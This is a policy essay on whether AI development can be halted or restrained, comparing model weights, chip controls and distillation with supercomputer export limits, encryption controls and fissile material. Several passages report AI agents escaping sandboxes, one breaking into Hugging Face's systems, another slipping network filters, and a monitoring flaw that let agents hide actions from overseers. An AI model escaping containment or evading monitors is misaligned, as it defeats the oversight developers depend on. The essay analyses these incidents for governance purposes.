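In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) see much merit in comparing AI chips to uranium, but no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. Releasing weights would be closer to letting people download enriched uranium than to publishing a weapon's design. Knowing how a weapon works is often not enough to build one, but someone with the weights and a moderate knowledge of machine learning can skip the expensive training run that chip controls are meant to block.

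Weights also preserve the results of the skill that went into making them, so the file would work as well as before even if every engineer who trained the model retired.

### Who holds the weights?

This difference from nuclear weapons matters only once the weights exist and have left their developer's control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. For the purpose of restraint, a more useful division is by who holds the weights:

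| State of the model | What someone can stop | Who can stop it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in training | The training run | The developer, or a government with authority over the developer or its data center | Saved copies of the partly trained weights, the code, the data and the staff's knowledge |
| Finished, with the developer holding the weights | All use of the model through the developer's service | The developer or its government | The weights, the work customers have already done with the model, and any stolen copy |
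| Published | New downloads from major websites, and commercial services that run the model | Website owners, cloud companies and governments, each within their own reach | Every copy that people have already downloaded |

Events in 2026 tested the first two rows.

### OpenAI stopped training, then started again

In July 2026 a research model at OpenAI got around the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused the research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each workload before letting it restart. In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement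 learning run was still on hold.

A second escape happened on September 20. An agent in a training run was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after that. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it "subsequently" decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

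OpenAI's pause in frontier model training ended on October 1. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. ChatGPT and the service for software developers kept running. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and planned to replace it with a new one.

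OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop its research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. The control works on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function into a program. This makes a halt technically easy once someone notices a reason for one. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, a research group that studies how to control AI systems, had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to Reuters.

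These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop, but weak evidence that it would stay stopped. OpenAI chose the timing itself, always intended to resume, and expected to pause again. The September pause lasted eleven days. OpenAI says the security work caused great cost and delay, but a developer can usually resume a paused run from saved weights within hours. By contrast, reviving the American supersonic airliner would have meant reassembling a workforce and persuading Congress to fund it. A long halt in AI therefore needs someone who keeps refusing to restart, and in September 2026 the American government did not want that role. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

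### Anthropic's customers had nothing to give back

The American government has, however, withdrawn finished models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order that covered only foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, recounts that Anthropic shut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

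*The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) calls this a recall, but it was much easier than recalling a car. Anthropic did not have to get anything back from customers, because they had used the models over the internet and had never held the weights. Anthropic kept the weights, so it could restore the service on July 1. Customers kept anything they had already written or built with the models.

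The article in Foreign Policy In Focus argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while other companies offered comparable abilities. That may be part of the explanation, but the government also got concessions from Anthropic, so it may have ended the ban because it had what it wanted. Three weeks is too short to tell whether customers would have moved to equivalent models and made the order pointless.

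If a government acts before a model is released, it can avoid having to take it away from users. Later in June, under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI at first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations that the government had vetted, but said it did not want this arrangement to become the long-term default. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could help Chinese developers sell competing models.

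Both interventions relied on improvised rules. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, writing for the legal site Lawfare, called the letter to Anthropic "standardless". In October the administration had still not published its framework for deciding such cases, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026). A government that wanted to keep a valuable model off the market for years would probably need a clearer legal basis. It would not need better technology, because whoever hosts a model can already turn it off.

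### Nobody can recall a published model

Developers cannot switch off a model after they publish its weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that they lose control at that point.

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating and programmers built new models from them. In July Meta published the next version itself. There is no case comparable to the Anthropic withdrawal in which a government or company retrieved every copy of a published model.

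A developer that publishes a model also loses the ability to supervise its use. OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests and, after releasing a model, compare activity across accounts to find people using it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But someone running a published model on private hardware has no account for a company to inspect, and can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

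Governments could still ban the use of a published model. Large companies would mostly obey, because they are audited and have offices and assets to lose, and cloud providers could refuse to run the model for customers. The ban might be enough if the worry was AI replacing workers across the economy. It would offer very little protection from a terrorist who needed only one working copy.

The naval powers of 1922 could tow their surplus battleships out to sea and sink them, and each power could check that the others had fewer ships than before. There is no such option for a published AI model. If a treaty required everyone to delete it, inspectors would have to look for a file that fits on a portable drive.

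### A few copies or ten thousand agents

Having a model's weights does not give someone the capacity to run it on a large scale. Sastry and colleagues note that large-scale deployment, like training, often takes thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI, for instance, used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

Suppose that someone wanted to run 10,000 agents with the 100-billion-weight model, and that each agent produced 50 fragments of text a second. At two operations per weight per fragment, the total would be

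10,000 × 50 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 10¹⁷ FLOP a second.

That would occupy 250 H100s if they worked as efficiently as they do in training. In practice it would take more, because chips usually achieve a lower share of their theoretical speed when they generate text. A stronger model with more active weights would need an even larger cluster.

The computing capacity needed to run copied models is scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reports an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to generate text with AI was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. A group with stolen or downloaded weights would have to compete with paying customers for chips.

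Controls on chips can limit how much someone does with a copied model, even though they can't remove the copy. Governments couldn't limit the use of encryption software this way, because any personal computer could run it. How much the limit helps depends on the danger. An army that wanted millions of automated analysts, or a company that wanted AI to run its research, would need a data center, but someone who wanted a single dangerous answer would need only a few chips for a few minutes.

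### How abilities spread without publication

Keeping a model's weights private slows the spread of its abilities but doesn't completely stop it. Other developers can still use distillation, training a new model on the first one's outputs without access to its weights. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained a small LLaMA model on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600, and the resulting model followed instructions much as OpenAI's did. Later that year, Berkeley researchers tested similar imitations and found that they copied the original's style better than its accuracy.

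Distillation has become more effective since then. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that a small model reasoned better after training on outputs from its larger R1 model than after undergoing reinforcement learning itself. It added that progress beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI looks for users who distill its models and can combine evidence from several accounts. Such monitoring can make distillation slower and riskier, but a company that sells answers to millions of people cannot guarantee that nobody will train a model on them.

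Theft transfers the whole model instead of an approximation. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 kinds of attack on a developer's model weights, including the recruitment of insiders. It is hard to know how often such attacks succeed, because thieves have reason to keep quiet and the developer may never find out.

Stealing an AI model could help a rival much faster than stealing the design of the atomic bomb did. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet engineers didn't test a copy until August 1949 because they first had to obtain uranium, build a reactor and extract the plutonium. A government that stole a model's weights and already had a suitable data center could be using the model within days. It would also have good reason to keep the weights secret, so a theft might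 give the model to only one rival.

Developers' own models could become another route. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI lets its staff use it with access to the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. At this stage, OpenAI watches especially for models that send confidential data outside the company. That precaution looks sensible after the Hugging Face break-in, because the model involved had escaped an environment built to contain it.

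### Four months behind

Publication, distillation and independent research keep open-weight models fairly close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models had trailed by about four months since January 2026 on its index, which combines many tests. The gap averaged eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

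These figures compare models that outsiders can use. Developers also have unreleased models that are stronger or more specialised. The main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, for example, was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to sell. The best published model is therefore probably more than four months behind the best model in existence.

A government that withdrew a hosted model could expect to keep the ability from the public for roughly four months, as long as others kept publishing models. The government order to Anthropic lasted 19 days. If it had lasted a year, on this trend, people could have downloaded a comparable model for most of that time.

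But the lag depends on decisions that developers can change. Training a model close to the frontier takes a large cluster, so there are far fewer organisations that can publish one than people who can download it. A government could forbid the organisations on its territory from publishing such models. Sastry and colleagues draw a similar lesson from nuclear history and recommend strong security and rules that take effect before dangerous weights become widely available.

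### Does copying rule out a freeze?

Copying a model does not make it more capable. If every government blocked the training of stronger models tomorrow, people could make a billion copies of today's best open-weight model and still have only today's abilities. The claim that copying defeats restraint is therefore right about recalling published abilities, but much too broad when applied to a freeze on new ones.

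Published weights make a freeze harder to maintain because they give everyone a better starting point. A developer can take a published model and go straight to the later stages of training, which can add a lot of ability, as they did for OpenAI's o3. Most people who download a model lack the compute OpenAI had for reinforcement learning, but a rule that covered only the first stage of training would still leave them room for large improvements. New software can also make an unchanged model more useful by giving it better tools or having several copies check one another's work.

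A freeze would work better against distillation. A developer that relies on distilling stronger models has less to gain if the leading companies stop producing them. It can catch up with the frontier, but will find it much harder to go further by imitation alone. If only the leading companies stopped, rivals that do their own research would keep going, and might reach the same level in a few months and then overtake them.

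That is a failure of coordination, and it would occur even if models could not be copied. Congress cancelled the American supersonic airliner, for example, and Concorde flew anyway. Copying also makes each lapse permanent. A country that broke a freeze on battleships could later scrap the ship, but a developer that trained and published a stronger model would raise the level of AI available to everyone. A freeze can tolerate some secret use of existing models, but very few releases of stronger models. As compute requirements fall, more organisations will be able to train and publish one.

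### One project or many?

If progress came suddenly inside one project, a government could at first stop the model with an order to its developer, because no one else would have the weights. Existing open-weight models would be far behind. The four-month lag comes from a period when many developers were improving at similar speeds, so a government could infer little from it about how soon others could repeat a breakthrough.

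The order would have to come in time, though, and the company would have to keep every copy secure. In September, OpenAI needed more than two hours to stop a run after its monitors had worked as intended. If a thief took the weights during a similar delay, closing the project would leave the thief with the only working copy. The project's own government might also prefer to keep a decisive advantage over its rivals.

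When progress is slow and shared among many developers, a single order accomplishes little. Governments would have to restrain every organisation near the frontier, and withdrawing one product would mainly send its customers to another. But each newly published model adds only a little to what people can already do. Governments have time to observe the harm from one generation of models before someone publishes the next, and to forbid that publication if the harm is serious. They could not undo the harm from models already in circulation, and some of that harm might appear only after people found new ways to use them.

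In 2026 the released models fit the second description better, with several companies close together and open-weight developers a few months behind. Unreleased models are harder to classify, because a breakthrough that a company kept secret would not show up in the gap between released models until another developer matched it or someone leaked it.

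## What happened when governments controlled computers and encryption?

Computers and encryption resemble AI more closely than battleships or gene editing do. Western governments tried to keep fast computers from the Soviet Union, China and other rivals. The United States tried to stop the spread of strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it. Computers were general-purpose machines that improved every year, and encryption was software that anyone could copy for free. In both cases, governments wanted to deny a technology to foreigners while their own companies kept developing it.

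### A few large machines from two countries

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep useful technology from the Soviet bloc. As McLoughlin and Fergusson recount in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), the members kept a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's exports. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to non-communist countries too.

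Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, says export controls on supercomputers were effective until the mid to late 1980s because the machines were large and few, and because buyers needed the manufacturer's help for years after the purchase. A smuggler would have had to hide the machine and then keep it running without that help.

When the Soviet bloc collapsed, its computing was far behind the West's. A joint study by the American and Russian academies of sciences found in 1991 that Russian manufacturers could not yet match the 386, the processor in ordinary American desktop computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson take the poor state of Soviet technology as a sign that CoCom's export controls had an effect. The controls probably contributed, but a centrally planned industry with little competition might have fallen behind anyway.

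### How officials measured a computer

Officials needed one number to compare machines with very different designs. They chose millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the part of the US Commerce Department that licensed exports, lays out the calculation in three steps. The exporter works out how many operations each processor can perform per second, adjusts for the length of the numbers it handles, and combines the processors. For a processor that performs *R* million operations a second on numbers *w* bits long, the rating is

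*R* × (1/3 + *w*/96).

A 64-bit processor gets full credit and a 32-bit one gets two thirds. Each additional processor sharing the same memory counts for three quarters of its rating. A computer with four 64-bit processors, each performing 500 million operations a second, therefore rates

500 + 3 × 0.75 × 500 = 1,625 MTOPS,

which made it a supercomputer in American law in 1994.

Anyone with the specifications could do this calculation, but it left out how fast a machine fetched data from memory and how well its processors communicated. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that a machine's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

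The first two limits below defined a supercomputer, which needed special safeguards. From 1996, the limits applied to licence-free sales to "Tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, India, Israel and Russia.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | New definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Rule for Tier 3 |
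| August 1999 | 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military from January 2000 | Rule for Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Announced for Tier 3 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 for both | Rule for Tier 3, announced in August |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Rule for Tier 3 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Rule for Tier 3, announced in January |

The export limit on computer speed rose almost a thousandfold in about eight years, doubling roughly every ten months. From 1996, close allies could buy computers of any speed, while countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost none.

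### Ordinary computers caught up

By 1993, Johnston reports, the 195 limit had begun to restrict sales of workstations, the powerful desktop machines used by engineers. An industry group complained that customers could turn mid-range workstations into supercomputers by swapping in boards with faster processors, like "a Lego set." The Clinton administration wanted to raise the limit to 2,000, but Japan would accept only 1,500.

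Officials knew that any new limit on computer performance would soon be out of date. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) set limits meant to stay useful for 18 to 24 months, but they remained in place for three and a half years. In *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), the bureau explained that it considered computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS impossible to control because shops and dealers sold so many of them. In August 2000 the government expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so it set the limit at 28,000. A new desktop computer in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, and under the 1996 rules many of these would have needed a licence to be sold to a family in China.

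Buyers could also connect many small computers into a cluster. By 1999 people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts. GAO concluded that limits on individual machines were ineffective, since a country could buy the parts without a licence and assemble them into a cluster that exceeded the limit. Its report pictured a cluster at a research centre in India, one of the countries the limits were meant to restrict.

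However, clusters performed worse than their ratings suggested. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that building a cluster was easier than operating one. Without the manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 also found that clusters did not match stand-alone supercomputers, so the controls still had some value, though clusters had weakened them.

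### The limit rose faster than it had to

Technology doesn't fully explain the increases. Manufacturers lobbied for them, and in 1993 the administration announced exactly the figures they had requested, according to *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*, a news report from the time. In 1998 GAO told Congress, in testimony also titled *Export Controls*, that American manufacturers had reported losing no sales in Tier 3 countries to foreign competitors. Its analysis suggested that Tier 3 countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from anyone else.

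The 2002 increase is the clearest example. An industry coalition asked for it, and the White House told Congress that ten named companies would soon be selling servers of about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted the companies for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. There was also little unmet demand. In 2001 exporters applied for just 16 licences for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the government approved all but one. The increase also undercut US allies, because the other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser body that replaced CoCom in 1996, kept their limit at 28,000.

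Since 1998 the law had required the president to justify each increase in the export control threshold for computers by reporting on foreign supply, every military use of the newly decontrolled computers, and the effect on national security. The president's August 2000 report covered 22 of 172 known military uses. GAO found the justifications inadequate in both 2000 and 2002, but the increases went ahead.

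By then the limit had risen above the computing power needed for most of the uses that worried the government. Computers rated at 190,000 MTOPS or less could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's military computing needs. The computing power needed to design a particular weapon does not increase when home computers get faster, so a limit that rises with the market will eventually exceed it.

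### Years of delay at first, then mostly records

The benefits of the controls to the United States in the 1990s are hard to measure. In 1990 the manufacturer Cray applied to sell a supercomputer to India. The deal collapsed in 1993, after a long review, when India built its own machine. American exporters called this a horror story, since they had lost a sale and gained a competitor. Supporters of the controls replied that the wait had slowed India's secret nuclear weapons work. Johnston reports both views, and neither side could show what India would have done with the Cray.

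The 1996 rule required exporters to record the buyer, use and price of every computer of 2,000 MTOPS or more, partly so that officials could track sales around the world. But it let exporters decide whether a sale to Tier 3 needed a licence. *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, from a congressional investigation of technology transfers to China, explains that before the rule, shipping a machine without a licence was enough to show a violation. Under the rule, prosecutors had to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer was doing military work.

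This system's weakness soon became obvious. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that a nuclear weapons laboratory had bought computers from the American company Silicon Graphics. The company said the Russians had told it the machines were for environmental science. A critic of the policy told Congress that Americans would probably never have known about the sale if the minister hadn't boasted about it.

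Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the government before shipping such machines to Tier 3 countries. If any of several departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The United States also managed to reverse some violations. China returned a Sun computer that had reached a military institute in Changsha, and Russia moved 16 IBM machines out of another weapons laboratory after two years of negotiations. But American officials struggled to inspect machines already delivered. In January 2002 they had more than 700 outstanding checks in China, because the Chinese government decided when they could visit.

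The controls therefore delayed rivals most when computers were rare and depended on their makers. Later, they gave the government an incomplete record of who had bought what, but still more information than it would have had without them.

### Why the United States classed encryption as a weapon

Until the 1970s, armies, diplomats and spies were the main users of strong encryption. Allied codebreakers had read German and Japanese messages during the Second World War, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) still depended on reading foreign communications. The State Department therefore put encryption on its Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles. Anyone exporting it needed the same kind of licence as an arms exporter.

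The strength of an encryption program depends partly on the length of its key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. A well-equipped agency could search all of the roughly one trillion (2⁴⁰) possible 40-bit keys, but nobody can search the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys. From 1992 the US government readily approved exports of mass-market software with 40-bit keys but generally refused stronger products, although Americans could use encryption of any strength within the country.

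In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. He hurried to release it because a Senate bill urged communications companies to ensure that the government could read messages. Friends put copies on the internet, and within days people overseas had them. Programmers outside the United States released an improved version in September 1992.

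The US Customs Service began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting munitions without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then MIT Press had published a book of PGP's source code, the instructions as a programmer writes them. The rules allowed people to export books, and a reader abroad could scan the pages and turn them back into a working program. European volunteers scanned more than 6,000 pages to do this with a later version in 1997.

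In 1994 the US government let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook containing encryption code but refused to let him export a floppy disk with the same code on it.

### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle and its source code. The State Department told him in 1993 that this required a licence. In 1995 he sued, arguing that the licensing system violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

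A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In May 1999 an appeals court ruled 2–1 in *Bernstein v. United States* that the export rules on encryption were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning they made people get official permission before speaking. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The ruling did not extend to object code, the version that machines run and people can hardly read.

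The ruling never became binding. The court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government changed the rules before they could decide. In April 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but it did not strike down the controls.

### What ended the encryption controls?

In January 2000 the Clinton administration let companies export encryption of any strength to most of the world, usually after a single technical review. People could post publicly available source code online if they notified the government.

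Copying made it impossible to keep PGP from anyone who wanted it, but didn't by itself end the controls, which lasted almost nine years after PGP left the country. Companies mostly obeyed them. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption to Americans and one with 40-bit encryption to foreigners, while other companies sold only a weak version of their products everywhere because maintaining one version was cheaper. The controls delayed strong encryption for millions of people who used whatever came with their software, but did little to stop a spy or criminal who was prepared to look for something better.

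The government risked losing in court on free-speech grounds, although no final judgment forced it to act. Commercial demand probably mattered more. Banks and shops wanted to do business over the internet, and foreign customers did not want encryption that the NSA could break. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. That year a bill to relax the controls had more than 250 sponsors in the House of Representatives. American companies were losing business, and the government could no longer claim that the controls kept much encryption from foreigners.

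The weak keys also no longer protected anyone. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message from Netscape's export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that had supported Bernstein, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days.

The export versions continued to cause harm long after the law changed, because programmers had left support for them in web software. In 2015 researchers discovered an attack, which they named FREAK, that could make many browsers and websites use the old export-grade keys. They could break one of those keys with about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable at first, including the NSA's own. Americans were exposed too, although the export rules had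 never required them to use weak encryption.

### Encryption is a poor guide to training

Zimmermann wrote PGP at home, and it ran on ordinary personal computers. The mathematics behind it had been public since the 1970s, so a government that suppressed one program could expect someone else to write another. To stop a frontier model, a government can look for the data center training it and order the owner to stop, but there was no comparable facility to find before PGP appeared.

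PGP is a much closer precedent for AI once a developer has published a model's weights. Its history supports the view that nobody can recall an open-weight model, and that a ban would restrain large companies much more than determined individuals. It is no evidence that a government could not have stopped the model from being trained.

Free-speech law might also protect some parts of AI more than others. *Bernstein* depended on the fact that people read source code, but nobody reads a list of 100 billion weights. A court might treat such a file more like object code, though it could also find another reason to protect it. Research papers and training code are much closer to Snuffle. American limits on publishing better algorithms would therefore face a stronger constitutional challenge than limits on chips or the size of training runs. This matters for proposals like MIRI's, which include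 limits on research.

The weakened browsers suggest a risk in building controls into hardware. If governments required chips to include a remote off switch, attackers might find a way to use it, and the chips could stay in service long after the agreement ended. Limiting a chip's speed would not create this risk.

### The threshold problem carries over

A limit on training compute has the same main weakness as the MTOPS limit. Both set a fixed number while technology improves, and both use computing power as a proxy for something more worrying. The government could keep the MTOPS limit workable by raising it, but a cap meant to hold AI at a constant level of ability would have to fall. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, then after two years a training run at the cap would produce a model that had once required eight times as much compute.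 Regulators would have to cut the cap to an eighth of its original level to compensate.

Cheaper chips would meanwhile let more companies reach the cap, and those companies would want it raised. Officials in the 1990s faced a milder version of this conflict and raised the limit every time. They were supposed to present evidence before each increase, which is roughly what Altman and Brockman propose for the limits on superintelligence, but the evidence they presented was poor. A similar system for AI would need someone with the power to refuse an increase, which GAO did not have.

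Clusters are less of a problem for a training cap than they were for export controls. The MTOPS limit applied to each machine, so a buyer could legally acquire a hundred small ones and connect them. A cap on the total operations in a training run covers all the machines together. Splitting the run across several sites could still hide it from inspectors, but would not make it legal. But an official could work out a computer's MTOPS rating from its specifications, which made it easier to check than a model's training compute.

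The export limits left American companies free to build faster computers throughout the 1990s, and the companies sold so many that the limits became absurd. This history is good evidence about denying a technology to rivals while developing it quickly at home, as the United States now does with AI chips. It is weaker evidence about a cap that also binds the leading developers, because such a cap would slow some of the progress that makes limits obsolete. Chips would still get cheaper, though, as long as people wanted them for games, science and running existing models.

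## How closely does compute resemble fissile material?

Export officials in the 1990s were trying to control computers that any dealer could sell, whereas nuclear controls apply to fissile material, which few organisations can make. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear weapon. Every nuclear explosive needs it, from the simplest bomb to a modern thermonuclear warhead, as Friess, Kütt and colleagues explain in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*. People who want limits on AI hope that advanced chips can be a similar chokepoint, an input that few actors supply and can therefore deny to others.

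Most arguments about this comparison focus on chips. The nuclear side also needs checking, because fissile material has been a weaker barrier than commonly believed.

### Why fissile material is hard to make

Uranium ore is fairly common, and companies mine it in more than a dozen countries, but less than 1 percent of the uranium in it is uranium-235, the isotope useful for a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which has the same chemistry and is only about 1 percent heavier. An enrichment plant turns the uranium into a gas and uses that small difference in weight to separate the two. One machine raises the proportion of uranium-235 only slightly, so the gas has to pass through a long series of them.

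Reactors make plutonium by converting some of their uranium-238. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium chemically. This is simpler than separating isotopes, but the fuel is so radioactive that operators have to work by remote control behind thick shielding.

Early enrichment also used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit, according to an article by the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). Few countries could afford a plant that needed so much power, and any country would have struggled to hide one.

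Governments slowly built their controls around these processes. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risks, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was at first "more signal than barrier", and that several states with active weapons programmes stayed out of it. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the exporting countries agreed on a "trigger list" of equipment and materials that they would sell only if the buyer accepted international inspection. They also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules.

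### How inspectors account for it

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plan their work around a "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, which would need more processing, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

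A skilled designer could build a bomb with less material than the IAEA's "significant quantity". The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, as Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it could hardly afford.

The agency also considers how quickly a state could turn the material into parts for a weapon. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1 to 3 months for material still in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors visit more often when the material could be converted sooner.

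Between visits, the operator keeps accounts much as a warehouse does. For each period,

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a facility starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, so it should end with 110. If inspectors measure 109.5, the half-kilogram gap could come from material stuck in the pipes, measurement error or theft. A plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could be wrong by 80 kilograms, which is ten significant quantities. Someone could take small amounts for months and stay within that error. Operators can also falsify records, substitute dummy fuel, or borrow material from another site during an inspection. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras.

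Much of the world's fissile material is outside this system. At the start of 2025 there were about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). Roughly 1,100 tonnes of the uranium was in weapons or available for them. Even the civilian plutonium is mostly uninspected. The panel's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) puts that stock at about 379 tonnes, of which international inspectors cover only 146. Governments have promised not to use the rest for military purposes.

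### Centrifuges weakened the barrier

The gas centrifuge, which had become practical by the 1960s, made enrichment much easier. It spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift to the outside. In the article that Milan quotes, Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it could have cost as little as $20 million.

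Officials foresaw this. In a document published with the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission reported that "it would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant. The contractor thought even a relatively underdeveloped country could do it, though help from a more experienced country would save time.

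Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes that nearly all states can now make basic centrifuges without foreign help or export-controlled materials, and that a secret programme would be very hard to detect. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says he bases this on the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and on conversations with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. The technical barrier faded during the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research programme at all remained difficult, and that difficulty seems to have defeated Libya and possibly Iraq.

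Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but built no weapons. Kemp argues that most states valued their economic and security ties more than a bomb, and Robichaud similarly credits alliances, the threat of sanctions and a shared norm against acquiring the weapons.

The controls still have some use, although Kemp is persuasive about what states can do. A state that has to design everything itself takes longer, spends more and runs a greater risk of discovery, and the delay gives other governments time to bargain with it or threaten it. Robichaud thinks Iran might have succeeded if it had been more patient.

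Chips don't need to be an impassable barrier, because fissile material has not been one for about forty years. But a chokepoint alone can also achieve less than the history of nuclear restraint might suggest. Most of the states that could have built a bomb decided they didn't want one, and far fewer governments feel that way about AI.

### From a lithography machine to a data center

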